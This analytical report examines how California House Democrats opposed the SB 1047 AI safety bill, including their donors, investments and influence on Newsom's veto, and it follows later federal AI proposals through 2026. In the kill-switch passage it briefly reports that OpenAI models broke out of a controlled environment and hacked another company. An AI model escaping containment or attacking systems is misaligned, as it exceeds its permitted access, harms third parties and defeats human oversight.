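Several federal proposals appeared in 2026. On 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Reuters' *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* (2026) reported that technology firms praised the draft and consumer groups criticised it.

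Scott Peters co-sponsored the House draft bill to regulate AI, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Of all the signers, he has done the most to turn the argument for federal regulation into a concrete proposal. The draft would set one national rule on catastrophic risk and pause the states' own. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered something in exchange for the state laws it displaced.

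Other Democrats thought the draft offered too little. The House Democrats' commission on AI, which Lieu helped lead, said on the day of the release that the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. Lieu promised that the commission would finish its own framework by the end of the year, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had asked the signers to lead on federal law, opposed the draft's preemption of state laws. Republicans did not unite behind the draft either. Their majority leader supported preemption but planned to look to the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than Obernolte, for AI legislation.

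Public Citizen, a consumer group, made an argument similar to Wiener's 2024 answer. It pointed out that Congress had failed to pass meaningful protections for children online or for consumers' data, and questioned why anyone should expect it to produce safeguards for AI now. It also complained that the federal draft would displace state action in favour of testing and oversight frameworks "that do not yet exist". Lofgren had made a similar objection to SB 1047, which she said relied on unfinished standards.

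Lofgren's committee took a less ambitious route, approving ten AI bills with bipartisan support on 25 June. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026) describes most of them. One would give a permanent legal basis to a federal centre that measures the risks of advanced AI systems. Others would have NIST run a database of flaws in AI systems and write guidance on how companies document their models. Lofgren's own bill was the Workforce for AI Trust Act. None of the measures she described would require a developer to test a frontier model or hold back a dangerous one.

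These bills fit her 2024 argument that the science should come first, since they would help build the tests and standards she had found missing. They also show how slowly Congress moves. One of them, the CREATE AI Act, would permanently establish the national computing resource for researchers, much as CalCompute was meant to do for California. Eshoo had introduced it in 2023, and Lofgren said it had been "ready for the finish line" in the previous Congress. Although it had little organised opposition, it had to start again under a new sponsor after Eshoo retired. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), from Zoe Lofgren's office, she said she hoped the House would take up all ten before the end of the year, but complained that Republicans had struck out or blocked several Democratic priorities.

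Lofgren had criticised the shutdown requirement in Wiener's bill. In July, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed one in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Lieu's office said the federal government needed "clear authority and process" to do this. In this respect the federal bill goes further than SB 1047, which mainly left shutdown decisions to the developer.

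### Khanna's proposal for a federal regulator

Khanna has moved further than any other signer. In September 2025 he told a conference that the problem was not too much regulation but that "we have no regulation", according to Axios' *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI* (2025). A year later he announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act, which he had not yet introduced when Stan (2026) summarised CNBC's account of it in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

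The bill would create a federal agency to license the training and deployment of frontier models, audit them, and set standards for testing and shutdown. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, and employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal charges. The bill would also ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and the agency approves the activity.

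Almost every part of this is stricter than SB 1047, which had yearly audits, civil penalties and no licences. Wiener had offered his bill as a milder alternative to licensing. A licence to deploy would also seriously hinder the release of open-weight models, which the members had wanted to protect in 2024. Khanna, who had signed the letter to Newsom complaining about "hypothetical existential risks", now told CNBC that there was "actually a civilizational extinction risk".

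Khanna can partly defend himself against a charge of inconsistency. He said in 2024 that legislation was needed, and AI systems have become far more capable since. A federal agency could also do things that California could not, and his bill would ask the administration to seek enforceable agreements with other countries and to use export controls against China. This matches two of the reasons Lofgren and Eshoo gave for leaving the subject to Congress. His earlier worry about burdens on entrepreneurs may not apply to his bill, because the agency would concentrate on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. But SB 1047 was also aimed at the largest developers and Khanna opposed it anyway, so the simplest explanation is that he changed his mind about the danger.

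The other signers, Barragán, Bera and Correa, do not appear to have led any of the main federal proposals on frontier AI, and neither does Pelosi.

### What Congress has enacted

Lofgren and Eshoo advised California to wait for Congress. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted no law that sets safety duties for developers of frontier models. It also has not passed a general privacy law or preempted the states' AI laws.

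Congress has acted on one of the present harms that Lofgren wanted legislators to put first. It passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act almost unanimously, and Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. So Congress can legislate on AI when the harm is visible and nearly everyone agrees on the remedy, but neither was true of the catastrophic risks that SB 1047 addressed.

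Deadlock on those risks was not inevitable in August 2024. If Democrats had won that year's elections, Biden's order might have survived and a federal safety law would have been more likely to pass. That makes the members' prediction more understandable, but they had asked California to take the risk that they were wrong.

They will soon have more power to act on it, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Lofgren is seeking to chair the Science Committee and wants "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". In October she and other senior Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which AI tools acted in ways their designers did not intend.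 Trahan plans bills to require independent testing of leading models and to clarify when companies are liable for harm. Both measures were central to SB 1047, and Wiener will be in the House when the bills come up.

The main obstacle to federal regulation is President Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules and whose veto would take two-thirds of both houses to override. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected stiff opposition from his administration, which has a hands-off policy. A month after the election, Democrats were still arguing that the pace of AI development demanded action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026). One policy analyst told Reuters that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year, or that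 a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

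## Constituencies, donors and investments

Some supporters of SB 1047 thought its opponents were protecting the technology industry, which employs many of the House members' constituents and helps fund their campaigns. After the veto, Teri Olle, who ran one of the groups that sponsored the bill, blamed the influence of the "deep pocketed tech industry", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Olle was explaining the bill's failure in general, but *Californians want controls on AI* (Lovely, 2024), an opinion piece in the Guardian, made the accusation against the members of Congress specifically.

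Lovely wrote that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together taken more than $4 million in political contributions from the industry, nearly $1 million of it from Google. The total covers their whole careers, and Lofgren and Eshoo had each spent about thirty years in Congress. Lovely also wrote that the industry made up "nearly half of their lifetime top-20 contributors". This presumably means nearly half the money from their twenty largest named sources, which is much less than half of everything they raised. Khanna alone raised more than $10 million in 2023–24.

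### What the contribution figures count

US law bars companies from donating to federal candidates, as Meta explains on its political spending page. So "money from Google" means donations from Google's employees or from its political action committee (PAC), a fund that collects money from staff and gives it to candidates. Industry totals such as those in OpenSecrets' *Alphabetical listing of interest groups* combine the two, and sort individual donors by the employer or occupation they report.

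A company's PAC donations are better evidence of its views than its employees' donations are, because the company's representatives choose which candidates the PAC supports, while an engineer who gives to a Democrat may care mainly about abortion or housing. Meta had opposed Wiener's bill, but its employees made 24 contributions to him totaling $33,902 for the 2026 election, according to the AI news site Transformer.

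Compilers of campaign data also report different figures. Vote Smart credited Khanna with $40,654 from Apple partway through the 2023–24 cycle, while Legilist lists only $33,025 from Apple staff for the whole cycle. The full-cycle figure should be larger, so the sites probably match employers' names differently, and such amounts are approximate.

The table below lists the technology and venture capital money shown in compilations of Federal Election Commission data for the eight signers and Pelosi. These amounts are partial, so the full totals would be higher. A dash means that there is no comparable figure, not that the member received nothing. The PAC amounts come from ProPublica's *PAC Contributions from Google Llc Netpac to Barragan For Congress* and its companion lists, and from *PAC Contributions* (2026), a profile of Lofgren by the conservative campaign group Turning Point Action.

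| Member | District in 2024 | Technology employers in or near it | Technology and venture capital money identified, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoe Lofgren | 18th: most of San Jose, Gilroy | Adobe, Cisco | About $82,000 from technology PACs; $44,350 from Google staff |
| Anna Eshoo | 16th: Palo Alto, Mountain View, Pacifica | Google, Meta, the venture capital firms of Sand Hill Road | — |
| Ro Khanna | 17th: Santa Clara, Cupertino, Sunnyvale | Apple, Nvidia, Intel | $161,030 from Google staff; $33,025 from Apple staff; $29,700 from staff of Accel, a venture capital firm |
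| Scott Peters | 50th: San Diego | Qualcomm | $7,300 from staff of Anduril, a defence technology company |
| Tony Cárdenas | 29th: San Fernando Valley | None of comparable size | — |
| Ami Bera | 6th: Sacramento suburbs | Intel's campus in Folsom | — |
| Nanette Barragán | 44th: Los Angeles harbour area | None of comparable size | $5,000 from Google's PAC |
| Lou Correa | 46th: Santa Ana, Anaheim | None of comparable size | $2,000 from Meta's PAC |
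| Nancy Pelosi | 11th: San Francisco | OpenAI, Anthropic, Salesforce | — |

Technology PACs gave Lofgren 13 percent of the $618,100 she received from PACs, more than any other industry. Accountants' PACs were second with $46,000, and a sugar company's PAC gave $10,000, the same amount as Intel's and Cisco's PACs each gave. Based on totals from Legilist, technology PACs and Google employees together supplied about 5 percent of everything she raised, not counting donations from staff at other technology companies.

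Khanna took only $2,000 from PACs. In the part of the cycle that Vote Smart covers, people in the electronics and internet industries supplied about $549,000, or 7 percent of what he had raised. Another $1.3 million came from "securities and investment", a category that combines venture capitalists with stockbrokers and hedge funds. Three venture capital firms were among his ten largest sources, with about $96,000 between them.

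According to ProPublica, Google's PAC had given Lofgren $10,000 in every two-year cycle since 2015–16, the most a PAC can give one candidate for a primary and a general election. Its last $2,500 of the 2023–24 cycle came on 18 October 2024, less than three weeks after the veto. ProPublica also lists declining contributions from Meta's PAC: $10,000 in 2019–20, $6,000 in 2021–22, and $5,300 from the start of 2023 to July 2024. Neither company increased its support for her as SB 1047 advanced, which fits a long and steady relationship better than payment for a particular letter.

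### The members who did not sign

The three Democrats who represented the core of Silicon Valley all signed the letter to Newsom, and Pelosi, who represented the home city of OpenAI and Anthropic, issued her own statement. Their districts probably help explain their opposition. But five of the eight signers came from outside the Bay Area: two from Los Angeles and one each from San Diego, Orange County and the Sacramento suburbs. Some Bay Area Democrats with technology companies nearby also stayed out of the dispute. Kevin Mullin represented the peninsula between San Francisco and Eshoo's district, and Eric Swalwell represented the other side of the bay.

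Gifts from Google's PAC allow a rough comparison, since it gave to members in both groups.

| Member | Area | Signed the letter | Google's PAC, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoe Lofgren | San Jose | Yes | $10,000 |
| Nanette Barragán | Los Angeles harbour | Yes | $5,000 |
| Pete Aguilar | San Bernardino | No | At least $5,000 |
| Ted Lieu | Los Angeles coast | No | At least $4,000 |
| Eric Swalwell | East Bay | No | At least $4,000 |

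ProPublica's lists show that Aguilar, Lieu and Swalwell, who did not sign the letter, received about as much in donations as Barragán, who did. Lofgren received more, but a company has good reason to support the senior Democrat on the Science Committee regardless of her position on a state bill.

Total PAC money does not separate the members who signed from those who did not either. Swalwell raised $634,420 from PACs, slightly more than Lofgren. His two largest sources were drug companies ($44,000) and electric utilities ($42,000), according to Turning Point Action, so technology PACs gave him at most about half of what they gave her. That difference would fit Lovely's argument, but Peters, who signed, raised $1.3 million from PACs, and Turning Point Action also lists drug companies and health professionals as his largest sources. No big software or AI company is among the five largest employers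 of donors to Peters or to Lieu, who did not sign. Mullin, who stayed silent, got more than half of his money from PACs and party committees, according to Legilist.

Committee membership separates the signers from the non-signers better. Six of California's 40 House Democrats sat on Energy and Commerce, which handles much of the House's technology legislation. Four of those six signed, compared with four of the other 34. Money could still have been an influence, because companies tend to give more to members of the committees that regulate them. With only eight signers, even complete totals of industry donations to the whole delegation could not reliably distinguish the effect of donations from that of committee work, local employers or a personal request from Lofgren.

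### What the companies wanted, and whom they lobbied

Most of the industry opposed SB 1047. Lovely wrote in The Guardian that Google, Meta and OpenAI resisted it fiercely, and that Andreessen Horowitz ran a "smear campaign" against it. Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, also opposed the bill. Government Technology reported that Wiener went to Y Combinator's headquarters in July 2024 to defend it, but Tan said afterwards that he had not changed his mind. On 28 August eight technology and business groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. The announcement, Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), cited the opposition of Pelosi and other members of Congress.

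Opponents also included Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which thought the bill would shut out people who build on open models. Its president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that the bill was like saying nobody should produce raw materials that someone might use to make something dangerous. Some people in the AI industry supported the bill. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, said California should probably pass it, according to a news report on iSideWith. More than 110 current and former employees of the five leading AI companies endorsed it, Lovely wrote.

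The members shared the industry's main argument about open models, but they did not repeat everything it said. For example, NetChoice complained in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that developers could not work out the "average market price" of cloud computing, because providers offer individual prices and discounts. Lofgren and Eshoo did not raise this with Rivas. In a footnote on whistleblowers that an OpenAI lobbyist would probably not have suggested, they cited a news report that OpenAI had illegally stopped employees from airing safety risks.

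The members' defence of open models is also an odd fit with their largest corporate source of donations, Google, which kept its most capable models closed. Google opposed the bill, but a member who wanted only to please the company could have done the same without defending open models. Meta had the most obvious commercial interest in that defence because it released its leading models openly.

No public record appears to show a company lobbying any of the nine on SB 1047, but a company could have done so without creating one. Federal disclosure law mainly covers attempts to influence federal legislation and policy, so a company that asked a representative to write to a governor about a state bill would probably not have had to report it. Companies that do file reports name the chamber they lobbied, not the individual member. California's rules cover lobbying of state officials. Congress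 has also exempted itself from the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders cannot use it to demand drafts of the letters or related emails.

The best evidence of contact is Lofgren and Eshoo's own statement to Rivas that their staff "constantly communicate" about AI risks with experts in industry, open-source development and venture capital, as well as in universities, civil society and federal agencies. This shows that investors had regular access to the staff who advised on the bill, but not which firms those staff spoke to about SB 1047 or whether the bill's supporters got as much of their time.

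Lovely also reported that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz was the first to publish the members' letter to Newsom. If so, somebody probably gave the firm an early copy, which suggests some cooperation over publicity. The letter overlapped so much with Lofgren's earlier one that her staff are the most likely drafters, and the early publication is not evidence that the firm wrote it.

Andreessen Horowitz also hired lobbyists with close ties to Governor Newsom, according to Lovely. The effect of its campaign is uncertain. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill and called the firm's campaign dishonest, described the firm as only one of several major opponents and "maybe not the one with the most political clout".

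### Pelosi's investments and other personal ties

The accusation against Pelosi concerned her family's shares more than her donors. Lovely reported that, according to her financial disclosure for 2023, her husband owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The range is wide because members of Congress report asset values in bands. Asked whether this was a conflict of interest, her spokesperson told The Guardian that "Speaker Pelosi does not own any stocks" and that Pelosi had no prior knowledge of any transactions and no later involvement in them.

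That reply addresses who owned and traded the shares, but not whether her household stood to gain from the bill's defeat. The household's direct stake was small. Each of the four companies was worth more than $1 trillion, so a first penalty of about $10 million would have been less than 0.001 percent of its value, or under $800 even on $80 million of shares. The family could have lost far more if the law had made investors less hopeful about AI, since a 1 percent fall in the four companies' shares would have cut the value of the holdings by $160,000 to $800,000.

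It is uncertain whether SB 1047 would have caused such a fall. If the bill had entrenched the largest AI companies, as Lofgren and Eshoo feared, it might have raised the value of some of the family's shares. The disclosure therefore shows a large financial interest in the performance of AI companies, but not a clear interest in the defeat of this bill. Lovely also mentioned a possible political motive, since many people expected Wiener to run for Pelosi's seat.

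Fei-Fei Li, one of the experts Pelosi cited, also had a commercial interest. She had founded World Labs, an AI start-up that had raised $230 million according to Fortune (2024). Lovely wrote that Andreessen Horowitz was one of its backers and that Li did not disclose the company in her article against the bill. Readers should have known about her company. It is unclear whether Pelosi knew about it, and many academics without start-ups shared Li's concern for open research.

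Lofgren's daughter is a lawyer at Google. Lovely reported that after journalists drew attention to this in 2021, a watchdog group asked Pelosi, then Speaker, to negotiate Lofgren's withdrawal from her roles in antitrust oversight. Eshoo and Khanna defended Lofgren and called the criticism "ad hominem". The job gives Lofgren a family connection to Google, which opposed SB 1047, but the complaint was about antitrust and came three years before the bill.

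### Other reasons for the members' position

Lofgren had an institutional reason to object, independent of any donors. Her committee was writing its own AI legislation and had approved nine bills in the weeks before the veto, though KQED noted that no committee had passed anything with the scope of SB 1047. Senior members usually guard their committee's jurisdiction. Lofgren also chaired California's Democratic delegation, according to Zoe Lofgren's office (2024), which helps explain how she could gather signatures from San Diego and Sacramento.

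Her advisers drew on critics of the industry as well as people in it. In the letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo cited testimony to the Science Committee in October 2023 by Emily Bender, a linguist known for disputing AI companies' claims about their products. They said it "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047". To support their warning about concentration, they cited an article in Nature that opposed leaving control of medical AI to big technology companies. These sources were typical of people who thought fears of catastrophe were a distraction. Many academics held that view, which also suited the companies in this case.

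Lofgren's opposition to restrictions on open models also fits her long support for an open internet. In 2011 she opposed the Stop Online Piracy Act, which would have made it easier to block foreign websites that hosted pirated material, and worked on an alternative. In 2013 she introduced a bill to narrow the federal computer crime law after the death of Aaron Swartz, an activist who faced prosecution for downloading academic articles in bulk. She also sponsored legislation to widen public access to taxpayer-funded research.

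Technology companies were already among Pelosi's supporters then. *SOPA Opera*, ProPublica's database on the piracy bill, lists $142,897 from the computer and internet industries for her 2010 campaign, compared with $17,850 from television, film and music. Because her convictions matched her donors' interests, the order of gifts and votes cannot show whether the convictions or the donations came first. Meta says its PAC supports candidates whose policy positions already match its views and interests, which is how companies usually describe their giving. Even if donations follow members' opinions in this way, they can still matter by helping those members stay in office.

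In 2021 she also opposed bills meant to break up the largest technology companies, which a belief in openness does not explain, because the bills had little to do with open research. The interests of employers in and around her district explain both positions more easily. Representatives from Detroit defend carmakers, and few people assume they were bought. But a district's employers and its voters can want different things. Lovely pointed to a poll, designed with an opponent of SB 1047, in which 62 percent of Californians supported the bill. The poll was statewide, so it does not show what people in San Jose thought.

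Some of the members needed donors less than the accusation implies. Eshoo had announced in November 2023 that she would not run again, as KQED's *U.S. House of Representatives, District 16* records, and Cárdenas was retiring too, so neither had another congressional campaign to pay for. Khanna did, and Google's employees were his largest identifiable group of technology donors, but two years later he proposed licensing frontier models, including Google DeepMind's. According to the campaign finance tracker on Citation Needed, donors in the AI and cryptocurrency industries had given $188,000 of the $12.6 million he had raised for his 2026 campaign, so he depended little on their money.

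## What the opposition changed in Sacramento

### The votes in the legislature

The members of Congress did not stop SB 1047 in the legislature. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved it on 15 August 2024, the day the eight members released their letter to Newsom. The Assembly passed it on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes a day later. Opposition did grow over the summer, as the bill history from the California Legislature shows:

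| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

The increase in votes against the bill came after Lofgren's first letter, but also after months of campaigning by technology companies and investors. Much of the increase was probably partisan. The Senate had nine Republicans by late August, matching the nine votes against the bill, and Republicans had little reason to follow Pelosi.

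Besides writing letters, Lofgren personally contacted state legislators before a key vote and urged them to reject the bill, according to a Politico story that the blog meetrajeshwar (2024) reposted as *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. The roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) suggests that she had limited success. Of the Assembly's 62 Democrats, 46 voted for the bill, seven voted against it and nine did not vote, two of them because they were ill. A bill needs 41 of the 80 possible votes to pass, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

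The members of Congress did not even persuade most of the state legislators who represented the same voters. Speaker Rivas, whose district overlapped with Lofgren's and who had received her letter, voted for the bill. So did San Francisco's two Assembly members, Matt Haney and Phil Ting, as well as Marc Berman of Palo Alto and Ash Kalra of San Jose.

Two of the seven Democrats who voted no were running for the seats of retiring signers: Evan Low for Eshoo's, and Luz Rivas for Cárdenas's, with his endorsement. The letters may have influenced them, but Low already represented part of Silicon Valley and had other reasons to side with its companies. No legislator or aide quoted in the main press accounts said that the letters had changed a vote.

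Early reports gave a lower count for the Assembly. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* reported 41 to 16 in the article and 41 to 9 in a photo caption, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* repeated 41 to 9 a month later. The counts probably differ because the presiding officer announces a result when the roll closes, and members can add their votes afterwards. On the same day, the presiding officer announced a vote of 42 to 0 on a bill about state hospitals, according to the transcript in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *Assembly Floor* (2024), but the official journal records a final count of 74 to 2.

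The letters may have had more effect on the bill's text than on the votes. The August amendments clarified the shutdown requirement, which Lofgren had criticised eight days earlier. But Fei-Fei Li had also criticised the requirement, and Wiener told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom while the state faced a large budget deficit.

### How industry groups used the letters

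Business groups cited the members' criticism to Newsom before the bill reached him. On 22 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked him to veto the bill if it passed, and said the Chamber shared "many of the same concerns" as Lofgren and Khanna.

Five days later, eight technology and business groups made a joint request, which R Street Institute, one of the eight, published as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). The groups objected mainly that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. In support, they wrote that they agreed with the eight members of Congress and quoted a sentence from the members' letter saying it was unreasonable to expect developers to control what users do. They did not mention that the members supported parts of the bill.

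A business appeal carried by Publicnow listed Lofgren and Pelosi under the heading "Leaders in Opposition". It also estimated that AI-related companies and their workers generated about $1.86 billion in state income tax in 2023, which was likely to interest the governor because the state had a deficit.

The industry had already opposed the bill for months, so none of these groups needed the letters to form its opinion. But because they used the letters, influence is harder to trace. An argument that began with Lofgren could have reached Newsom through a lobbyist.

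### The veto message beside the letters

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In his veto message, he accepted more of Wiener's case than the House Democrats had in their letters. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", but he objected to SB 1047's approach.

| Subject | The letters | The veto message |
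|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The bill lacked a "sound evidentiary basis" | State rules "must be based on empirical evidence and science" |
| Present harms | The bill neglected harms that AI was already causing | Other bills, which he had signed, dealt with "specific, known risks" |
| The state's role | States should defer to Congress on this subject | California may need to act alone, "especially absent federal action by Congress" |
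| Size of model | The thresholds were arbitrary, and the bill would hurt small companies | The bill overlooked smaller models that might be just as dangerous |
| Open models | Liability would discourage their release | No mention |
| Where a system is used | Little discussion | The bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions |

The first two rows match closely. On the role of the state, however, Newsom's message differs from the letters. He wrote that he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no part in regulating the national security implications of AI. That comes close to a direct answer to Lofgren and Eshoo, who had sent him a copy of their letter to Rivas.

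Newsom and the members both disliked the size threshold, but for nearly opposite reasons. The members worried about burdens on small developers, while he complained that the bill left small models out. His argument about where a system is used is closer to the business coalition's preference for regulating misuse.

One phrase in Newsom's veto message suggests that someone in his office had read one of the members' letters or a lobbyist's account of one. In its August summary of Lofgren's letter to Wiener, CalChamber wrote that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same eight words to describe the guidance that NIST's AI Safety Institute was developing, which is probably not a coincidence. But staff can look for good phrases after a governor has made up his mind, so the match is better evidence that the letters helped him explain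 the veto than that they caused it.

Many of the bill's supporters doubted that the veto message gave Newsom's real reasons. The blog thezvi pointed out that he had warned of a "chilling effect" on small developers only weeks before objecting that the bill did not cover small models. It attributed the veto instead to worry about the industry, lobbying, or thoughts of running for president. If the message did not give his real reasons, comparing it with the letters cannot settle how much they mattered. His earlier warning was closer to Lofgren's concerns than the reason he eventually gave.

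### How Lofgren, Pelosi and Wiener responded

Lofgren commended Newsom the same day. In a statement published by House Science Committee Democrats, she linked the veto to her letters and repeated her demand for empirical data, but did not claim to have persuaded him. She added that Congress and the Biden administration were "both moving on AI governance", and did not mention that Newsom had left open the possibility of California acting without them.

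Pelosi thanked Newsom on X less than an hour after the veto. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes her praising him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate", a hope she had expressed in August. She had also repeated on KQED radio, the day after the Assembly vote, that the bill was ill informed.

Senator Scott Wiener thought the veto message contradicted itself, complaining in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that it faulted SB 1047 both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called the suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped write it. He also said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill, which implies that the governor's office had not raised them.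 He was glad that Newsom accepted a role for California.

Wiener could have asked the legislature to override the veto, but that takes two-thirds of both houses and would have been unusual, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). More than two-thirds of the Senate had voted for the bill, but the Assembly vote had fallen six short of the 54 needed for an override.

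### Who influenced Newsom

Politico's account is the fullest, and it treats the members of Congress as a secondary factor in the veto. It called their opposition, which began with Lofgren and culminated with Pelosi, "another blow" to Wiener, and it described Pelosi as close to Newsom. But most of the story is about Newsom's ties to the technology industry and the state's dependence on the industry's taxes. It called the veto one of his "least surprising" moves of the year. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, especially from the industry behind the largest swings in the state's income tax revenue.

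Newsom described a more open decision. At a Salesforce conference in mid-September, he listened backstage while two AI experts argued about whether he should sign. Days before the veto, he told the Los Angeles Times that the outcome of such a bill "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive that person was. If he meant this, a well-timed call from Pelosi could have mattered a great deal, but so could one from Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce and godfather to Newsom's oldest child, or from any of the donors who opposed the bill.

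Several accounts single out Ron Conway, an investor who had supported both Newsom and Wiener. In 2021 he helped organize the technology industry against an attempt to recall Newsom and gave $200,000 to the campaign. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of SB 1047, suggested that Conway might top the list of people to whom Newsom owed favors. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, also named Conway, along with Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant whom Andreessen Horowitz had hired as a lobbyist. Both outlets had wanted the bill to pass and were explaining its defeat, so they may have overstated the influence of wealthy opponents they already disliked.

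Company lobbying is easier to document. Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times, but that total covers dozens of other measures as well as SB 1047. OpenAI also asked Newsom for a veto, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI and that businesses might leave California. Lofgren had made both arguments, so Newsom would have heard them from OpenAI even if she hadn't.

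Newsom also faced pressure to sign the bill. More than a hundred Hollywood figures supported it, as did the actors' union, Elon Musk and most poll respondents. But London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener, publicly asked for more work on the bill before it went forward.

Only a few writers give the members of Congress the decisive role. Lovely wrote in The Guardian that the "death knell probably came from" Pelosi, but offered no inside account of Newsom's decision. Roll Call said more cautiously that a mixed group of critics, including members of Congress, had "helped torpedo" the bill.

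### Whether the members tipped the decision

The best evidence would be a statement from Newsom or an aide that he had meant to sign the bill until Pelosi or the members objected, but no such statement appears to exist. Private records might show the same thing, but California's public records law exempts the governor's correspondence, and phone calls leave little trace. Fortune reported that Pelosi "urged Newsom not to sign the bill", which goes further than her public statement. Fortune may have been referring to a private request or loosely summarizing the statement. None of the main accounts describes a conversation between Pelosi and Newsom about SB 1047.

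The timing does little to show that the letters influenced Newsom, either. He had regularly warned against overregulating AI, and in mid-September, a month after the letters arrived, he was still presenting himself as undecided. A shift from leaning toward signing in July to opposing the bill in late August would have suggested more strongly that the letters mattered.

Newsom's record on other bills suggests that he might well have vetoed SB 1047 without the House Democrats' opposition. In 2023 and again in 2024 he vetoed bills to require human operators in self-driving trucks, although a powerful union wanted them and no comparable group of House Democrats had asked for a veto. He sometimes signed bills that technology groups opposed, including one in 2024 to limit "addictive feeds" for children. But that bill did not threaten the development of AI, where he wanted California to keep what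 he called its "dominance".

Newsom's choice of experts for his new working group on AI is a more interesting clue to Pelosi's influence. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, whose criticism of the bill Pelosi had cited. But Newsom had already met Li, who interviewed him on stage earlier in the year, so he could have chosen her without Pelosi's involvement.

Newsom would probably have vetoed the bill even without the House members' opposition, but it made the veto easier to defend. Pelosi may have done more in private, but there is little public evidence of it.

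### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Wiener revived his effort to regulate AI in January 2025. He told KQED, in *California Lawmaker Ready to Revive the Fight Over Regulating AI*, that he had "immediately" started talking to supporters and critics of SB 1047 to look for a way forward, and that he might use recommendations from Newsom's working group. He did not say whether the critics included any of the members of Congress.

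The bill that resulted, SB 53, is close to what Lofgren and Eshoo had told Rivas they could support: CalCompute, whistleblower protections, and public reporting by developers. The first version contained only CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Wiener added the reporting rules in July, after the working group published its recommendations.

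Under the final law, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework explaining how they test for and guard against catastrophic risks. Smaller developers of frontier models only have to publish basic information about each new model. This partly addresses Lofgren and Eshoo's concern about small firms, because a newcomer that trains one very large model no longer has the same duties as an established company.

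The new law requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours for every incident. The new law also protects employees who report certain risks.

CalCompute changed very little between SB 1047 and SB 53. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* describes an unpaid 14-member consortium to plan it, the same size as the one in SB 1047. The consortium's work still depends on money from a later budget.

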